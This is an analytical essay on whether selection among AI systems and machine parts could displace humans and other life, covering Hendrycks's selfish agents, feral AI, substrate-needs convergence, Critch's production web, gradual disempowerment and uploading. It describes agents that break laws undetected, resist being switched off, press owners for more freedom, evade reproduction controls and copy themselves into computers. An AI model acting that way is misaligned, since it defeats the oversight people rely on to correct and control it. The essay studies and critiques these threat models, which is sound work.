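change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors that a system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its successors. The covariance term measures selection. The other term measures changes to the trait between one generation and the next, which engineers can make large in machines. Suppose half of a company's AI agents cut corners, and these are copied 10% more often than the rest. Selection alone would raise their share to 52.4%. If engineers also retrained one in ten of the corner-cutting copies to stop, the share would fall to 47.1%. Machines can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions without selection determining which traits they end up with.

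Selection can also be slow. If a type of machine starts as one in a million and grows 1 percentage point a year faster than all the others, it reaches parity with them after

ln(1,000,000) / 0.01 ≈ 1,400 years.

After 1,000 years it would make up only about 2% of the total, and after parity it would need another 460 years to reach 99%. Faster growth shortens these times. In an economy that expanded by 60% a year, close to Binder's estimate for today's production methods, a type that grew one-tenth faster than the rest would have an annual growth rate 6 percentage points higher and reach parity in about 230 years. The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts, that the type breeds true and that nobody intervenes.

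### What selection would favour

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early general statement of the danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined uploads and artificial minds that could copy themselves freely. Some would spend part of their resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as art, play and friendship. Others would put everything into growth and gradually outnumber them. In another scenario, uploads hand over one mental task after another to specialised software, until the civilisation is still productive but nobody in it is conscious. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, could control evolution in the long run.

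Hendrycks expects trouble much sooner, from ordinary commercial and military competition. If one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options, so they will do better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. Rivals will copy them. Agents that resist being switched off, or persuade their owners to give them more freedom, will spread for similar reasons. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning only that their behavior spreads their own information at others' expense, whether or not they have bad intentions.

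His argument is strongest where customers can't check what they are getting, because an agent that only seems useful can then spread as well as one that is. It is weaker where customers can check, because an AI system that spreads by reliably doing what people ask is just as successful in evolutionary terms, and selection does not make it hostile to them.

### Domesticated or feral

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems reproduce in an open environment and control erodes. They find that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even among very simple programs like those in Tierra.

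Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, had made much the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Both philosophers accept that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The two sides disagree about how close that danger is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry examines one of the systems that worried Müller and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which software agents produce new versions of themselves. Boudry considers this breeding, because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have descendants.

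Müller and colleagues reply that the comparison with farm animals is misleading. Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait made them harder to control. AI developers select for intelligence, which might make AI harder to control. Boudry points to chess programs, which have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that write and run code.

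The biologists' best point, made in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that evade the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks feral AI will probably appear one day. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

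The comparison with parasites is less reassuring than it sounds. A parasite with only one host species usually dies out if it wipes out that host, but a parasite with several can survive the loss of one. The chytrid fungus infects hundreds of amphibian species and has wiped out dozens of them. Machines that could maintain themselves without organisms would depend even less on other species surviving.

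Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can only test how a complex system behaves, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models broke into computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour. A program that copies itself once also doesn't have a lineage, which would need a continuing supply of computers and electricity that the owners failed to cut off. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators have no way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

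Nearly all of this debate concerns software and its effects on people. Substrate-needs convergence extends the argument to hardware and to all organisms.

### The nine steps

The independent researcher Forrest Landry developed the theory, and his student Remmelt Ellen has spent years explaining it. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, states the conclusion in its strongest form: a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem cannot, even in principle, be compatible with biological life, so the only safe course is not to build one.

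Hendrycks treats whole AI agents as the competitors. Landry and Ellen apply selection to the parts of a single AI system, including its code, chips, robots and factories. In their view, some parts would spread faster than others even in an AI with no rivals. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo 2024) breaks this argument into nine steps. Petillo takes no position on whether the argument is true and aims only to show that it is plausible. His summary concerns artificial superintelligence, which he defines as AI powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself.

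| Step | Claim | Support in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system can fully sense, model or control its surroundings | Argued from noise, limited sensors and simplified models |
| 2 | Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects it cannot foresee | Argued together with step 1 |
| 3 | Some of those effects produce parts that pursue growth more than intended | Argued by analogy with cancer and parasites |
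| 4 | Selection favours such parts | Treated as uncontroversial |
| 5 | Keeping the original goals would take more control than any system can have | Illustrated, without a proof |
| 6 | Parts that serve their own needs gradually replace the others | Argued with step 3, but depends on step 5 |
| 7 | Machines and organisms have incompatible physical needs | Asserted, with chipmaking as an example |
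| 8 | Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over organisms | Asserted, with a reference to arguments elsewhere |
| 9 | The machines expand and destroy all biological life | Inferred from the rest, with the burden of proof on sceptics |

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, since they hold for governments and bacteria as well. Step 3 needs more care. If factories build only what a central plan orders, a chip that happens to draw extra power doesn't get copied more often unless it influences the plan. In the forum thread *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*, Ellen gives an example of something small influencing something much more capable. The parasite *Toxoplasma* gets into a rat's brain and makes the rat attracted to the smell of cat urine. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces in the cat. Code that slightly biased what the factories ordered could spread in a comparable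 way, without anyone designing it to. This makes step 3 believable for a large system that keeps learning and rebuilding itself, and if step 3 holds, step 4 follows almost by definition.

### Do machines need a dead planet?

Petillo calls step 7 uncontroversial and observes that making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. Ellen gives a fuller argument. A human body runs on continuous chemical reactions that need roughly room temperature. Computer hardware keeps its shape because its materials are inert at such temperatures, and reshaping it takes extreme heat. Ellen concludes that the two sets of needs hardly overlap, and that selection among machine parts would push the planet towards the conditions machines need.

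But hardware that tolerates a wide range of conditions doesn't need all of them. A chip that can run at 80 °C also works at 20 °C. Chip plants seal their furnaces and poisonous gases inside equipment, and people work in the same buildings every day. There are better reasons to expect a conflict. Oxygen, moisture and salt corrode metal, so machines might last longer in air that no animal could breathe. They would also compete with plants for sunlit land, and give off heat. Yet sealing a machine in a case of dry nitrogen costs far less than changing the atmosphere, and James Lovelock thought that machines would need the biosphere to keep the planet cool. Step 7 is therefore too strong as stated. Machines and organisms would conflict over land, sunlight and air, but they could coexist if something limited the machines' growth.

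Step 8 also depends on circumstances. Ellen points out that electric motors are stronger than muscles and that software copies itself faster than people can teach one another. He also concedes that machines need more resources to get started, which people currently provide. Cells are still much better than machines at making more of themselves from simple materials.

For step 9, Petillo compares machines with human industry. People have some hope of not ruining the natural world because they depend on it, as local collapses have taught them. Self-sufficient machines would lack this reason to stop. This is one of the argument's best points, and it makes severe losses easy to imagine, but it gives much less support for the loss of "all biological life". Taking over a habitat is worthwhile only if it yields more resources than it uses up, and the deep rock where some bacteria live would yield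 almost nothing. Petillo considers a similar objection, that machines might spare the last pockets of life because these wouldn't be worth consuming. He answers that sceptics must explain why any part of the biosphere would stay off limits forever. But the outcome is supposed to be certain, so the argument's defenders have to show that no part would stay off limits.

### Whether enough control is possible

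Both sides in the discussion under Petillo's summary identified step 5 as the crux. If a self-sustaining AI could control its own parts, it could keep its original goals, and the remaining steps would not follow. Petillo says that proving step 5 is beyond the scope of his post. When a reader asked where to find the proof, a defender of the argument gave none, replying that people might not recognise it as a proof and would first have to spend a lot of time on the premises.

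The claim is also hard to assess because nobody has said how to measure control. Step 5 states that one quantity is always larger than another, but neither has a unit. Ellen lists stages of control, such as sensing, modelling, simulating and correcting, and argues that errors multiply from one stage to the next. He is right that no system can track every effect of its own parts, since each monitor has effects that need monitoring too. But keeping Earth habitable only requires catching the effects that spread and do serious harm, and those eventually become large. A system could notice that the oceans were warming without tracing the cause to a particular transistor. Ellen objects that temperature is a misleadingly easy example, because countless other conditions matter to organisms and some would escape any built-in detection.

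**Copying errors.** One critic suggested that a well-designed AI could protect itself with error-correcting codes, which add redundant information so that a computer can detect and repair damage. These can make copying errors as rare as anyone likes. Suppose that an AI's goals take up a trillion bits, that it keeps several copies and compares them every hour, and that each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A majority vote among *n* copies, with *n* odd, gives the wrong answer for a bit with a probability of about

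C(n, (n+1)/2) × p^((n+1)/2),

where p is one in a million and C counts the ways to choose which copies fail. With three copies, about 26 billion errors would get through in a million years. With nine, the chance of even one would be about one in a million. Eleven copies would keep the chance of any error over a trillion years below one in 100,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so they would have to be far apart and not share the same faulty checking program.

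*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) relies partly on such techniques. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. If the argument is right, step 5 is false.

Ellen replies that error correction works on bits, and that errors become harder to define at higher levels. A computer can check whether a stored sentence has changed, but it can't so easily check whether a neural network still interprets the sentence the same way, or whether a thousand factories still act on it. New hardware and newly learned code also have no original to compare them with. This is a serious reply, and Finnveden and colleagues treat the drift of goals and institutions as separate problems from storage. One possible remedy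 is to store early versions of the AI unchanged and run them occasionally to judge later ones. Nobody has shown either that this would work for trillions of years or that it must fail.

**Small faults.** Another critic pointed out that engineers already run very complicated systems with few failures by adding backups and not working at the limit of what is possible, so that small errors cancel out instead of accumulating. A defender of the argument replied that a Boeing aircraft lost a door panel in flight, despite inspections that should have prevented it, because several minor lapses had combined in a way nobody was looking for. Accidents like this show that control is imperfect, but not that failures must keep getting worse. Airliners have become much safer over the decades.

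Defenders also appeal to chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian* compares a self-sufficient AI to the psychohistorians of Isaac Asimov's novels, who try to steer a civilisation while "always one chaotic interaction away from total unpredictability". Petillo's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity, which nobody can predict far ahead. But controlling something doesn't always require predicting it. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable path governed by the gravity of the Sun and Earth, and its operators keep it from drifting away with a small thruster burn every few weeks. This works because they know what to measure and can correct errors faster than the errors grow. We don't know whether both would be true of a planet-wide machine economy, and chaos theory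 alone can't settle the question.

Petillo's summary gives no time scale. One reader suggested that the proofs might hold only over infinite time, in which case the Sun could destroy life on Earth long before the machines did. Petillo replied that the original arguments don't assume infinite time. Ellen puts the time scale at decades to centuries, and reports Landry's estimate that selection among machine parts would cause ecosystem-wide extinction in under 500 years. His reasons are that machines could reuse functions people have already built, copy code easily and replace their hardware in days to months. These are reasons to expect faster evolution than among early cells, but they don't establish how much faster. To grow from one in a million to half the population in 500 years, a variant would need an advantage of about 2.8 percentage points a year throughout, which is possible, but only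 if nothing suppressed it.

**Suppression.** A unified system, such as Bostrom's singleton, could look for such variants and remove them. It would not need to catch them all, because a variant that grows 1 percentage point a year faster than the rest will lose ground if the system removes more than 1% of its copies each year. Variants that hid would do better, as the comparison with antibiotics suggests, so the system would have to find new hiding places faster than the variants did. This kind of control sometimes succeeds. People eradicated smallpox with a vaccine and a surveillance programme that were both far from perfect, because the virus ran out of hosts before it found a way round them, but it is the only human disease they have eradicated.

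Ellen thinks a machine's safeguards would be weaker than they look. Evolution supports the human immune system because people with better defences leave more children. But safeguards that protect organisms would do nothing for the machines' own growth, so selection would tend to remove them. This argument holds if systems with different constraints compete. If a unified system copied its safeguards along with everything else and repaired any part that lacked them, selection would have much less variation to act on.

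### What cancer shows

Both sides can use the comparison with cancer. Every cell in a body carries almost the same genes and normally works for the whole, yet cells still arise, without anyone designing them, that multiply at the body's expense and sometimes kill it. This supports steps 3 and 4, and shows that a common origin and purpose don't guarantee that the parts will keep working for the whole.

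However, the body suppresses most such cells, and suppression can be more effective in larger species. Elephants have many times more cells than people but die of cancer less often. They carry about 20 copies of a gene that helps to prevent tumours, while people have one. Control therefore does not necessarily fail as the number of parts grows. Petillo himself leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be better or worse at suppressing variants than the human immune system is at suppressing cancer.

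The comparison fails in two ways, and both favour the argument's defenders. Elephants evolved their defences because elephants with fewer tumours had more calves, but a single worldwide machine system would have no rivals, so it would have to design its defences in advance. Tumours also harm the body they grow in, whereas a machine part that pursued growth might strengthen the whole system and harm only the organisms around it. The system would then have no reason to remove that part unless its goals included protecting those organisms.

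### A pressure, not a certainty

Selection would act on any machinery that made its own replacements with some variation. Landry, Ellen and Petillo are right that this pressure would act within a single AI system as well as between rival ones, and that good intentions at the start would not remove it. If many independent systems reproduced with no authority over them, selection would probably tend to favor the machines that grew fastest, and organisms would lose land and energy to them. The claim that this is inevitable depends on step 5, which remains unproved, and on steps 7 and 9, which are overstated.

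The replies give less assurance that organisms would survive than they might seem to. Finnveden and colleagues' techniques would preserve any goals, including goals under which organisms have no value. A machine civilisation that had locked in such goals could destroy most biological life, on purpose or through neglect, without any drift in its goals, and the same error correction would then help the civilisation last.

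## An economy that no longer needs living things

Landry and Ellen start from machinery that can already sustain itself. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has described how ordinary companies might build such machinery through a series of profitable decisions, without anyone planning it. In his account, companies first stop needing people as workers and later stop needing them as customers. After that, they have no commercial reason to keep people or other organisms alive.

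### The production web

Critch told this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many companies and governments hold power and none is in charge. The story begins with software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster, so they start to prefer trading with one another. Eventually some of them form a group that can supply everything it needs, which Critch calls the production web.

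*TASRA* (2023), which Critch wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, names six industries in the web. Materials companies supply metals and chemicals, real estate companies supply sites, and construction companies build on them. Utilities provide power and freight companies move the goods. The sixth industry, "precision manufacturing", uses robots that can build almost anything, given materials, electricity and a place to work. Farming, medicine and education are missing because machines don't need them.

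For some years people do very well, with cheap goods and generous payoffs for redundant workers. But the companies' software learned its goals by imitating human business leaders, so it pursues some mixture of profit, size and market share. The boards can no longer follow what it does. Once the companies can manage without human customers, less and less of their output benefits people. Eventually they use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air. Running out of oxygen is unlikely, since burning all known fossil fuel reserves would consume well under 1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Losing farmland and fresh water is more plausible.

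Critch tells three versions of the story. Companies automate managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate themselves, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. All three end the same way because competition removes whoever resists automation. He concludes that repairing or shutting down one AI system would achieve little if a rival took its place, and that people would have to reduce the competitive pressure.

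The story depends heavily on precision manufacturing, which would have to include chipmaking and all its suppliers. The web therefore can't do without people until industry reaches nearly full closure, but people could lose control before then. *TASRA* compares them to ants that feed on acacia trees and lose the ability to digest anything else, so they must defend the trees. A population that relied on automated companies for food and medicine could not easily shut them down, even if those companies still employed some technicians.

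### Industrial dehumanization

In 2024 Critch used the term industrial dehumanization for the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy with no humans in it. He expected pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict would then kill people. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out, and a further 50% chance that it would escape that disaster but die out through industrial dehumanization. This means that if humanity survives the first risk, it has about a 77% chance of dying out from the second. Critch thought the process would most likely become irreversible in the 2030s, and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050.

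These are one person's estimates, which Critch bases on long experience of forecasting and conversations with colleagues, and he offers no model that others could check. The timetable also leaves little room for delay. Binder's growth rates would be fast enough to meet it, but they are upper limits. Critch's confidence also rests partly on his expectation that between 1% and 10% of people will tolerate the change because they accept machines as humanity's successors.

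Critch writes about human survival, but his list of industries that serve humans and not machines includes agriculture and environmental restoration, which also keep other organisms alive. Wheat and cattle cover so much land because people buy food, and restoration projects depend on taxpayers and donors. If these people lost their purchasing power, both industries would shrink. Wild species would not necessarily suffer from the decline of farming, since forest often grows back on abandoned fields, but they would suffer if somebody else wanted the land.

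A rough calculation shows how the bidding for land might go. Suppose electricity sells for a low price of $10 a megawatt-hour. At 37 watts per square metre, a hectare of solar panels would earn about $32,000 a year before costs. A hectare of good wheat, yielding eight tonnes at $200 a tonne, earns $1,600. To match the panels, wheat would have to sell for about $4,000 a tonne. The quarter of a tonne needed to feed one person for a year would then cost $1,000. People with even a modest income could pay that, so some farms would survive. People with no income would starve unless somebody fed them. A wild meadow earns nothing, so it would last only if the law protected it or an owner chose to keep it.

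### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from the economy to culture and the state. It holds that all three serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, but more importantly because none of them can run without people. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses depend on people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

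AI could remove the second reason and so weaken the first. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, since Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

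Like Moravec, they think culture could stop depending on humans to carry it. Ideologies that destroyed their believers have so far tended to disappear with them, but one that machines created and passed on could spread without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect systems such as the economy and the state to worsen each other's failures rather than correct them, because influence passes between systems whether or not it helps people. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more. If citizens respond by asking the state to share out the wealth, they come to depend on the state as it stops relying on them.

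The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide very little, or absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent such disempowerment, and making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

Other organisms have even less protection, because they have never had votes or money and have relied on people who value them. A factory owner who needs workers cannot make a whole region's air unbreathable or its water poisonous, which also gives many animals and plants some protection. An automated factory would remove that limit, and only law or the owner's conscience could replace it.

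Responding to the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if engineers learn to make AI do what its users want, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, assume that technological progress will continue without interruption. A war or a financial crash could interrupt it, but that would only postpone the problem unless governments used the time to deal with it.

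Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, gives the fullest reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes. He accepts the point about culture but finds the economic argument unconvincing. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the machines and collect the income. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the hardware, and governments could tax whatever was left. He therefore expects wealth and power to end up with a small group of humans. He thinks this is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though AI systems do what people want.

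That would be bad for most people, and it would leave the fate of other species to the preferences of a few owners. They could turn half a continent into a nature reserve or cover it with solar panels.

### Life as property

The economist Robin Hanson also expects ownership to survive. In *Envisioning Artificial Life*, he predicts that human organisations and machines will merge within a thousand years into a new kind of life that spreads far beyond Earth. He contrasts this new life with cells and animals.

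| Feature | Biological life | Hanson's artificial life |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Each organism feeds and reproduces largely by itself | Most creatures can do neither alone and depend on a whole civilisation |
| Invited | Organisms reproduce whenever they can | Makers produce a creature when they expect demand for it |
| Designed | Offspring resemble their parents, with random changes | Designers draw on any earlier design |
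| Governed | Little coordination beyond small groups | Firms, law and governments limit conflict |
| Owned | Organisms hold only what they can defend | Creatures must make, buy or inherit what they use, and investors often own shares in them |

Hanson also calls artificial life advanced, informed and varied. As in Butler's comparison with ants, a creature need not reproduce by itself to belong to a system that reproduces. In Hanson's scenario, somebody has to pay for each new creature, so owners and governments can slow or stop its spread. This differs sharply from substrate-needs convergence, where parts spread because they can.

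Property would protect whoever held it at the start. Humans now own nearly everything, so they would begin with a great advantage. Wild organisms own nothing, so in Hanson's scenario they would be secure only if they earned enough to cover their upkeep or belonged to someone willing to keep them.

### Wages, land and capital

How much people would need their property depends on what happens to wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. In the simplest case, where machines take part in all work,

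output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to do everything that people do, and A is the output from each unit. People earn A × H in total, so their share of income is

H / (Q + H).

As computing power, Q, grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero while wages stay level. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a brain performs at least 10¹⁶. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, H, the computing needed to replace all eight billion people, is about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. Labour would earn half of all income once computing power had grown 80,000-fold, and about 1% after another hundredfold increase.

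Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI, though some workers would be worse off. His reasoning is that people could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so if a competitive economy employs them elsewhere, their work must be worth at least as much there. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for something scarce, such as land or energy. He thinks the danger is limited because AGI would help expand the supply, and because rents would rise and people own the land. The second reason applies only to people who own land.

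*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), a set of slides by Korinek, describes humans and machines in the same terms. Both consume goods to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labor. The main threat is scarcity, because both also need a resource in fixed supply. Machines could gain a growing share of that resource by earning and saving more than people, by outwitting them, or by force. Korinek lists three remedies: a guaranteed subsistence income, a "human reservation" of property set aside for people, and efforts to steer technology.

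Some economists doubt that production could continue without human customers. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, imagines an island whose owners want only 200 fish and coconuts. Their machines could produce 10,000 but stand idle because nobody else can pay. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, calls it a fallacy that demand must come from humans, since machines can produce for other machines. The two arguments assume different owners. Imas's islanders have all they want, and an economy run by such people would leave plenty of room for other organisms. A single owner who wanted to expand without limit, whether a person, a state or an AI system, would supply the missing demand.

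Capital income would also be very unequal. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, recounts Thomas Piketty's finding that large fortunes grow faster than small ones because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Most people might therefore depend on tax-funded payments or charity. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold before everyone on Earth could receive the equivalent of $500,000. That growth would take about 16 doublings, whereas Binder's solar panels cover all the land after 8.4. Unless wealth came to need far less energy, growth on that scale would leave no room for wild organisms. Giving away a larger share, or giving each person less, would require much less growth.

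### What happened to working horses

Machines have already pushed working horses out of the economy. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage reproduced on the page *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways and steam engines had taken over some of their work, but horses still ploughed fields and hauled goods short distances. After the internal combustion engine arrived, their number fell to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark remarks that there was always some wage at which horses could have stayed employed, but it would not have paid for their feed.

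Restrepo's wage result does not cover this case. The horses' feed took land that had other uses. Their long success before 1901 also did not predict what happened next, because earlier machines had left them work that only they could do.

But horses owned no land to live on or rent out, and they could not vote, strike or choose whether to breed, so their numbers fell when their owners had no further use for them. Britain still has several hundred thousand, mainly because people enjoy riding them. The comparison with horses fits people well only if they lose their property and political rights. It fits crops and livestock better, since they depend on customers as horses did. Wild species never worked for wages, and they are safe as long as nobody can make better use of their land or somebody is willing to protect it.

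Owners can lose power even when nobody confiscates their property. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares future humans to the landed aristocracy, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost their dominance. A commenter on the forum version replies that aristocrats were individuals, many of whom gained from industry or became industrialists themselves. Both are right. The aristocrats lost relative power, but their families remained comfortable. However, an aristocrat could learn to run a factory as well as anyone else, an advantage that people facing AGI might lack.

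### Keeping power after work has gone

Critics of the production web asked Critch why a company whose AI obeyed its shareholders would ever stop serving them. He answered that boards would loosen their own control, because regular meetings with an automated chief executive slow the company down. The board would therefore tell the executive to carry on without them. Each board might wish the others would stop doing this, but a board that stopped alone would slow its own company down while its competitors kept going.

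The strength of this argument depends on how much supporting people and keeping them in control would slow growth. Suppose two groups of companies each own half the economy. One reinvests everything and grows by 50% a year. The other spends 1% of its output on people and grows by 49.5%. After 15 years, long enough for panels to cover all the land in Binder's tables, the second group would still own nearly 49% of the economy, and the 1% it spent on people would be worth about twice today's world output. But if human oversight slowed its growth to 40% a year, its share would fall to about 26%. The danger comes much more from slow decisions than from the cost of feeding people, and owners could reduce it by having trustworthy AI systems do most of the checking. Davidson adds that only a few states and companies lead in AI, so they might agree on limits.

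Critch proposes keeping the industries that care for people rich and influential, and he has started a healthcare company partly for this reason. He wants humans to act as a special interest group that wins favourable rules for itself. One reader asked how people could keep such rules without economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch replied that he had no model for that, because humans must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He gave humans about a 15% chance of succeeding.

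He concedes that protection can't last long once people lose power, but they may need less power than the question suggests. Farming produces less than 2% of the European Union's income, yet the EU spends about a third of its budget on farm policy. A fully automated hospital company would still need patients who could pay, so it would have a reason to lobby for them. Small interests like these do well where governments still answer to people. If machines also ran the ministries, the courts and the army, the hospital company's lobbying would count for much less. A nature reserve has no comparable industry to lobby for it.

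## Replacement by choice: uploading, merging with machines and naming AI as heir

Nobody plans for the companies in Critch's production web to push people aside, but some people would choose to be replaced by machines, or would like to become machines themselves. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, opposes both wishes but distinguishes between them. Many technologists want future beings to be extensions of us, people who have transformed themselves through enhancement and uploading. AI successionists would instead build autonomous machines from scratch and let them displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island".

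The investor Peter Thiel wants humans to transform themselves. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts that when a newspaper columnist asked him whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for some time before saying yes. He then said that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

Human bodies would disappear whether everyone on Earth uploaded their minds or made way for separate machines, but only uploading might allow the people themselves to survive.

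### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Existing implants do little of what uploading would require. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, and experimental devices let paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer. The experimental devices read signals from a few hundred or a few thousand points in a brain of about 86 billion neurons, without replacing any of them.

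In *Mind Children*, Moravec described how a mind could be moved from a brain to a computer. A robot surgeon measures a thin layer of the patient's brain and simulates it on a computer. The patient is awake and can press a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation. If the patient feels no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on the computer. The argument that the patient survives has four steps.

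1. An artificial neuron could respond to every input exactly as the original cell did, so the rest of the brain would carry on as before.
2. Replacing one neuron would not end the patient's consciousness or turn them into somebody else.
3. The surgeon could repeat this for every neuron, and no single replacement would be the fatal one.
4. So the patient is still there at the end, conscious, in an artificial brain.

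As it stands, the argument is invalid. Consciousness might fade a little with each neuron replaced, just as plucking hairs one at a time eventually makes someone bald. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to repair the argument by asking what fading would be like. Halfway through, a patient who used to see bright red might see only a dull pink. The artificial neurons do the same jobs as the old ones, so the patient would still sincerely report bright red. Chalmers found it very hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about their own experience. He concluded that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised, not on what it is made of.

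The philosopher John Searle raised a worse possibility, in which the patient goes blind during the operation and tries to say so, but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. The difficulty is that the patient has a new thought, that he is going blind, while every part of his brain works just as it did before. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory avoids this difficulty because it implies that the patient would not notice anything. The theory ties consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system. An ordinary computer has almost none of the right pattern, so on this theory, even a perfect simulation of a brain would feel next to nothing while reporting that it felt fine.

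If Tononi is right, neither pressing Moravec's button nor asking the patient afterwards would prove that the patient's consciousness had survived. The first step is also doubtful in practice, because neurons respond to chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue, and they change their structure as they learn. A device that copied only their electrical pulses might alter the patient from the beginning.

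Identity is a separate problem. If a machine scanned a brain without harming it and started a copy, the copy would remember the patient's childhood, but the patient would still be alive and would hardly agree to be killed because the copy existed. Replacing the neurons gradually seems safer because there is only ever one candidate for being the patient. But if someone kept the discarded neurons and put them back together, there would be two. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like these that identity matters less than people think, and that having someone in the future with one's memories and character is about as good as surviving. People who accept this can regard uploading as survival, while those who think a person is a particular living animal will believe that the person dies and an imitation takes their place.

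### How far brain emulation has got

Emulating a brain requires a map of its neurons and connections, a model of how each of them behaves, and a computer fast enough to run the model. Mapping has advanced furthest. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and in 2024 a collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing roughly half a billion connections. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than that sample, and a human brain is more than 2,000 times larger than a mouse's.

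The amount of data is a serious obstacle. The images of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which researchers published in 2024, take up 1,400 terabytes. At the same resolution, a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need

1,400 × 1.2 million ≈ 1.7 billion terabytes.

The method also involves cutting the tissue into extremely thin slices, so the owner has to be dead.

Modelling is further behind. A wiring map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how each cell responds to its inputs. Decades after mapping the roundworm, researchers still could not reproduce everything it does. Simpler goals are within reach. A simulation based on the fly map correctly predicted which neurons make a fly start feeding when it tastes sugar, even though it treated every neuron as the same basic electrical device.

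Leaders of AI companies have shown interest in uploading, though the science is far behind. Torres reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains well enough to be digitised later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that uploads "might someday" help humanity transcend its physical limits, but that they also carry risks.

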